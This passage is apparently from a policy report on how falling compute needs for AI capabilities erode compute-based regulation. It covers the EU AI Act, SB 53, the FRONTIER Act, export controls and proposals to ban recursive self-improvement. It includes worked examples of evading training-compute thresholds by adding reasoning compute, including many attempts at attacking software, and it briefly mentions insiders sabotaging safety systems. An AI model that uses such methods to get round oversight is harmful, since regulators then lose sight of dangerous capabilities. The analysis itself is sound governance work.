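where r is the starting value and both distances are in orders of magnitude. The table applies this to 4 orders of magnitude, the middle of the range for proofs and programs solved once in 100 attempts, and to 9.5, the revised midpoint for training.

| Starting value of r | Accelerating stretch with headroom of 4 | With headroom of 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
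| 1.36 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 2.7 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 4.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

At Tadepalli's central value, acceleration would end after efficiency had risen by 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude, or two- to fourfold. Efficiency would keep rising after that, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Measured in orders of magnitude, the gain before acceleration ends would only double if the headroom doubled, but it would grow about tenfold if r rose from 1.07 to 2.7. Large headroom is therefore weak evidence for a sudden jump unless the returns to research are also high.

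A limit on software would not stop growth in hardware. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using the energy available on Earth, but companies would have to build factories and power stations first.

### Signs that a jump is under way

A gradual acceleration would be hard to recognise at first. Suppose time horizons now double in 3.6 months and each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, as in the earlier table for r = 1.2. After about a year, horizons would be only 1.6 times as long as if the doubling time had stayed at 3.6 months, a difference well within the measurement error for a single model. Several successively shorter doublings on the same set of tasks would be better evidence of acceleration than one remarkable result.

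Researchers could tell whether developers had found a better constant factor or a smaller branching factor, b, by comparing the savings on short and long problems, since only a smaller b saves proportionally more on longer ones. They could do this with open models, whose operations they can count. If a new model used a tenth of its predecessor's compute on 5-step problems and a thousandth on 15-step problems, developers would have reduced b.

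Three other observations would point specifically to a software explosion. Capability would keep accelerating at a company whose training and experiment compute had stopped growing. Models would start to do well on tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing evaluations that METR's staff want to use. Larger teams of AI agents would make proportionally faster progress. Trammell proposes testing this by giving teams of different sizes the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

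Outsiders may see these signs late, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public Claude models could conclude that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged, whereas the data on internal models show a continuing acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) tracks the company's agent use, number of experiments and scores on a capability index, data that would reveal a change sooner.

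## What happens to rules that count compute?

Laws that use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will probably take 10²⁵ within seven months to two years. These laws can still identify the largest developers and give governments time to prepare, but they can't permanently keep a capability rare. They also don't count reasoning compute.

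### Current thresholds

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm. It presumes a model is in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's online text of the law, *Article 51*, showed no amendment to this rule as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as the number of parameters and the size of the dataset.

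California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the state's technology department, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so changing the threshold takes a new law.

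The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action beyond its referral to two committees that day. The bill would override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

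US export controls limit chips instead of training runs. Under rules from October 2023, companies need a licence to sell China a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for some chips scoring below 21,000 case by case. It had previously refused nearly all of them.

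The strictest well-known proposal is a draft treaty that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations worldwide and require governments to monitor runs above 10²².

The American threshold may already be too high. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counted all the compute that the laws count, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Many of them probably exceed the EU's threshold.

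### How fast a threshold decays

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by n orders of magnitude in

years = n / log₁₀ g

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The 20-fold rate is what MIRI expects overall for the year after its study.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Time until 10²⁵ is enough | Time until 10²⁴ is enough | Fall over two years |
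|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 100-fold |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years | 400-fold |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 3,600-fold |

At the two ends of MIRI's 80 percent interval, the first tenfold fall would take five months or 3.3 years.

Over time, a fixed threshold can also cover many unremarkable models while still missing an efficient dangerous one. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and trains at 40 percent of its peak speed. A run of 10²⁵ operations then costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, argued that a draft bill from Anthropic that uses the 10²⁵ figure would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

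Legislators have responded to these two problems differently. EU law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and lets it raise or lower the figure. The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to take algorithmic efficiency into account at least every two years, but would only let the official raise the threshold, even though efficiency gains most obviously call for lowering it.

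### Reasoning compute as a second gap

All these thresholds count the operations developers use to build or modify a model, but not the operations the model performs when someone uses it. A model below a threshold can therefore become more capable after release without any change to its weights.

In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, perhaps 4.5 times as many reasoning operations made up for a tenfold cut in training compute on science questions. A developer could therefore train a model with just under 10²⁶ operations and, on this kind of test, match one trained with nearly 10²⁷. A problem that would have taken one H100 an hour would take four or five. The extra compute would be very expensive for a chatbot with a billion users, but it hardly matters to someone with a single valuable problem, such as finding a flaw in a particular bank's software.

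A determined user could use much more compute. A thousand H100 chips running for 28 hours at a tenth of their peak speed perform 10²² operations, a ten-thousandth of the American threshold. With the model from the earlier examples, that is enough for 2.5 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts and a reliable checker exists, the user has a 92 percent chance of at least one solution. Running an attack on software is a fairly good check, because the software either breaks or doesn't. Checking a biological weapon would take a laboratory experiment, so extra attempts would help much less.

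More reasoning compute can make up for only a limited amount of missing training, but that amount grows as reasoning becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for reasoning keeps falling about threefold a year, the 4.5-fold penalty for using the smaller model will disappear in about 16 months.

### Why compute might still matter

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, is the best-known defence of compute rules. They accept that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but point out that it also lets the developers with the most compute build better systems. Suppose one company can run 10²⁷ operations and another 10²⁵. A tenfold gain in efficiency makes these equivalent to 10²⁸ and 10²⁶, so the first company still has a hundred times as much effective compute. It will usually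 be the first to discover a dangerous new capability, and regulators who watch a few such companies can learn about it before it spreads.

A hundredfold lead in compute gives 4.2 years of warning if others catch up at threefold a year, two years at tenfold and 1.1 years at 60-fold. The leader may keep its advantage longer, because some innovations, such as the transformer, save more compute at larger scale. Developers also need chips to find new methods and test them at scale, so export controls can slow a country's algorithmic progress as well as its training runs.

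Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reply that a constant lead in compute becomes less and less useful, and that even a growing one eventually does. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Their formula for a model's loss in predicting text is

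loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

where C is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of compute can remove the 1.7. With these figures, the leader's advantage peaks at a loss difference of about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years the leader is spending over $300 million on each model, but the difference has shrunk to 0.09, because both models are approaching the same limit.

The main weakness of this argument is that a small difference in loss can matter a lot. A model that gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, while a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes it only 13 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. They also accept that it may never disappear in contests, where a slight edge can decide who wins.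 Their formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems they can make steadily harder.

The data are mixed too. On one knowledge benchmark, the gap between the best model overall and the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has narrowed quickly. But with parameter counts as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or even growing.

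Much of the disagreement depends on which danger a rule is meant to prevent. In cyber defence or military competition, being ahead is what matters, and compute can preserve a lead. If the danger is that someone will use a model to design a pathogen, it hardly matters that larger models are better still. Once anyone can train a model good enough to do this, supervising the largest developers no longer prevents the harm. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before then a governance window, in which a few organisations can study powerful models and prepare safeguards.

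### Lower thresholds and capability tests

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 10²³ in three years to keep covering the same capability. A run of that size costs about $140,000 at the rental prices above, so regulators would have to supervise university groups and thousands of small companies. If the rate is threefold, the threshold should fall only to about 4 × 10²⁴, so a schedule written into law today could be wrong by a factor of nearly 40. LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommends periodic reviews by a named body with the expertise and information to update the definition.

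LawAI also recommends using compute only as a first filter and adding tests of what models can do. The EU's rules already allow this. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for now and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

Capability tests avoid the decay problem, but nobody knows whether the rules apply to a model until it has been built and tested. The result also depends on how much reasoning compute the testers use. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts on average. Testers who make 100 attempts have a 90 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of at least one. Testers would have to estimate how much reasoning compute the best-funded attacker could afford, and repeat the tests as reasoning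 became cheaper.

Capabilities are also hard to define in law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, sets no compute threshold. The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a new AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

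### Compute at use and rules for companies

Governments could close the second gap by requiring data centres to report customers who use unusually large amounts of compute. But 10²² operations could be millions of attempts to break into one system or 100 million ordinary chat replies. To tell them apart, the data centre would have to look at what its customers are doing, which threatens their privacy and trade secrets. People could also avoid the rule by running open models on their own chips or by dividing the work among several providers. And a reporting threshold would become less effective as reasoning needed less compute, just as a training threshold does.

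Limiting the supply of chips restricts both training and use without anyone having to inspect the work. Export controls do this for particular countries. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on the dangers of AI. It would affect harmless uses as much as dangerous ones. Existing data centres would also keep gaining capability, because the compute needed for reasoning falls threefold each year, so the same chips can solve three times as many problems as the year before.

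Another option is to regulate companies by size. Some risks arise inside a company whichever model it is training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites how developers handle new algorithmic secrets and whether they watch for insiders sabotaging their safety systems. Spending also remains a useful measure as algorithms improve, because a company that spends billions on AI research is likely to be near the frontier even if each of its models takes little compute.

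Recent proposals mostly keep a compute threshold and add a test of company size. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt the small start-ups Sacks worries about. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties, including continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But the bill would not cover a company that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations, however much it spent.

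Size limits miss small developers who catch up cheaply, often by training on a larger model's outputs. Under Anthropic's framework, large developers would watch for unauthorised copying of this kind and report it to the government. That could slow the spread of capabilities, but it wouldn't affect a small company that found an efficient method of its own.

A rule that can't change is a particular problem when progress is fast. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the bill for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, while overriding state laws on frontier AI. Outside evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal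 court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The FRONTIER Act has a similar standard of harm but would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days and defend the decision afterwards.

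The argument for the draft's approach is that it protects developers from arbitrary government orders. Hashim also says its provisions on security and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the section on state laws. The company's June framework had recommended that an agency review which developers the rules cover at least once a year.

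### Limits on algorithmic research

All the repairs so far respond to algorithmic progress after it happens, but governments could instead try to slow it. If the training compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year rather than tenfold, any threshold would stay meaningful about twice as long. The MIRI treaty combines its cap with restrictions on research because, at tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ in two years.

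US politicians have focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna announced legislation that includes a temporary ban on it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). In November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason reports. Such a ban would target the feedback loop that could make compute thresholds outdated fastest.

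A ban on AI self-improvement would be difficult to write and enforce. AI agents already help with research at OpenAI, so a ban would have to say how much help counts as self-improvement. The same research can make models cheaper or safer, or let them use less energy. Officials can count the chips in a data centre, but the description of a new training method may fit on a page, and researchers can try out many ideas on small models. Restricting publication would raise free-speech questions, and a ban in one country might move the work to another. A less drastic option, which Anthropic recommends in its framework, is to make automated research one of the risks that developers must test for and report.

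### Which repair suits how much headroom

The best choice depends on how far the compute needed for a dangerous capability can eventually fall. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and uses the same rental price and chip speed as before.

| Headroom in orders of magnitude | Operations eventually needed | Time on H100 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 chips for 9.5 months | $140 million |
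| 1 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips for 4 weeks | $14 million |
| 3 | 10²³ | 100 chips for 4 weeks | $140,000 |
| 6 | 10²⁰ | 1 chip for 3 days | $140 |

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability could fall only by another factor of ten, lowering the American threshold once, to the EU's figure, would be enough to keep such models covered. Regulators could know every developer able to train one, and export controls would remain a serious obstacle. If reasoning compute also had little room to fall, a reporting threshold for inference compute would remain useful.

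With three, a falling threshold soon covers too many developers to supervise. Rules for large companies, combined with capability tests, fit better because they apply to the organisations likely to reach a new capability first. They would give several years' warning at threefold a year, but only 20 months at 60-fold.

With six, anyone who had a good computer could eventually train the model, and no rule for developers could cover them all. Limits on research would then matter most, because no other fix delays this outcome for everyone, but they would also have to last the longest. The alternative is to make the capability less harmful. The second half of Anthropic's framework recommends disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and better-protected infrastructure, which Anthropic warns take years to build.

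The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the compute needed to train an equally capable system can likely be cut by much less than the revised estimate of 6 to 13 orders of magnitude. But a government that waits to find out will have less time to prepare. If the cost fell tenfold a year, it would drop from $140 million to $140,000 in three years, which is less time than many of those defences take to build.
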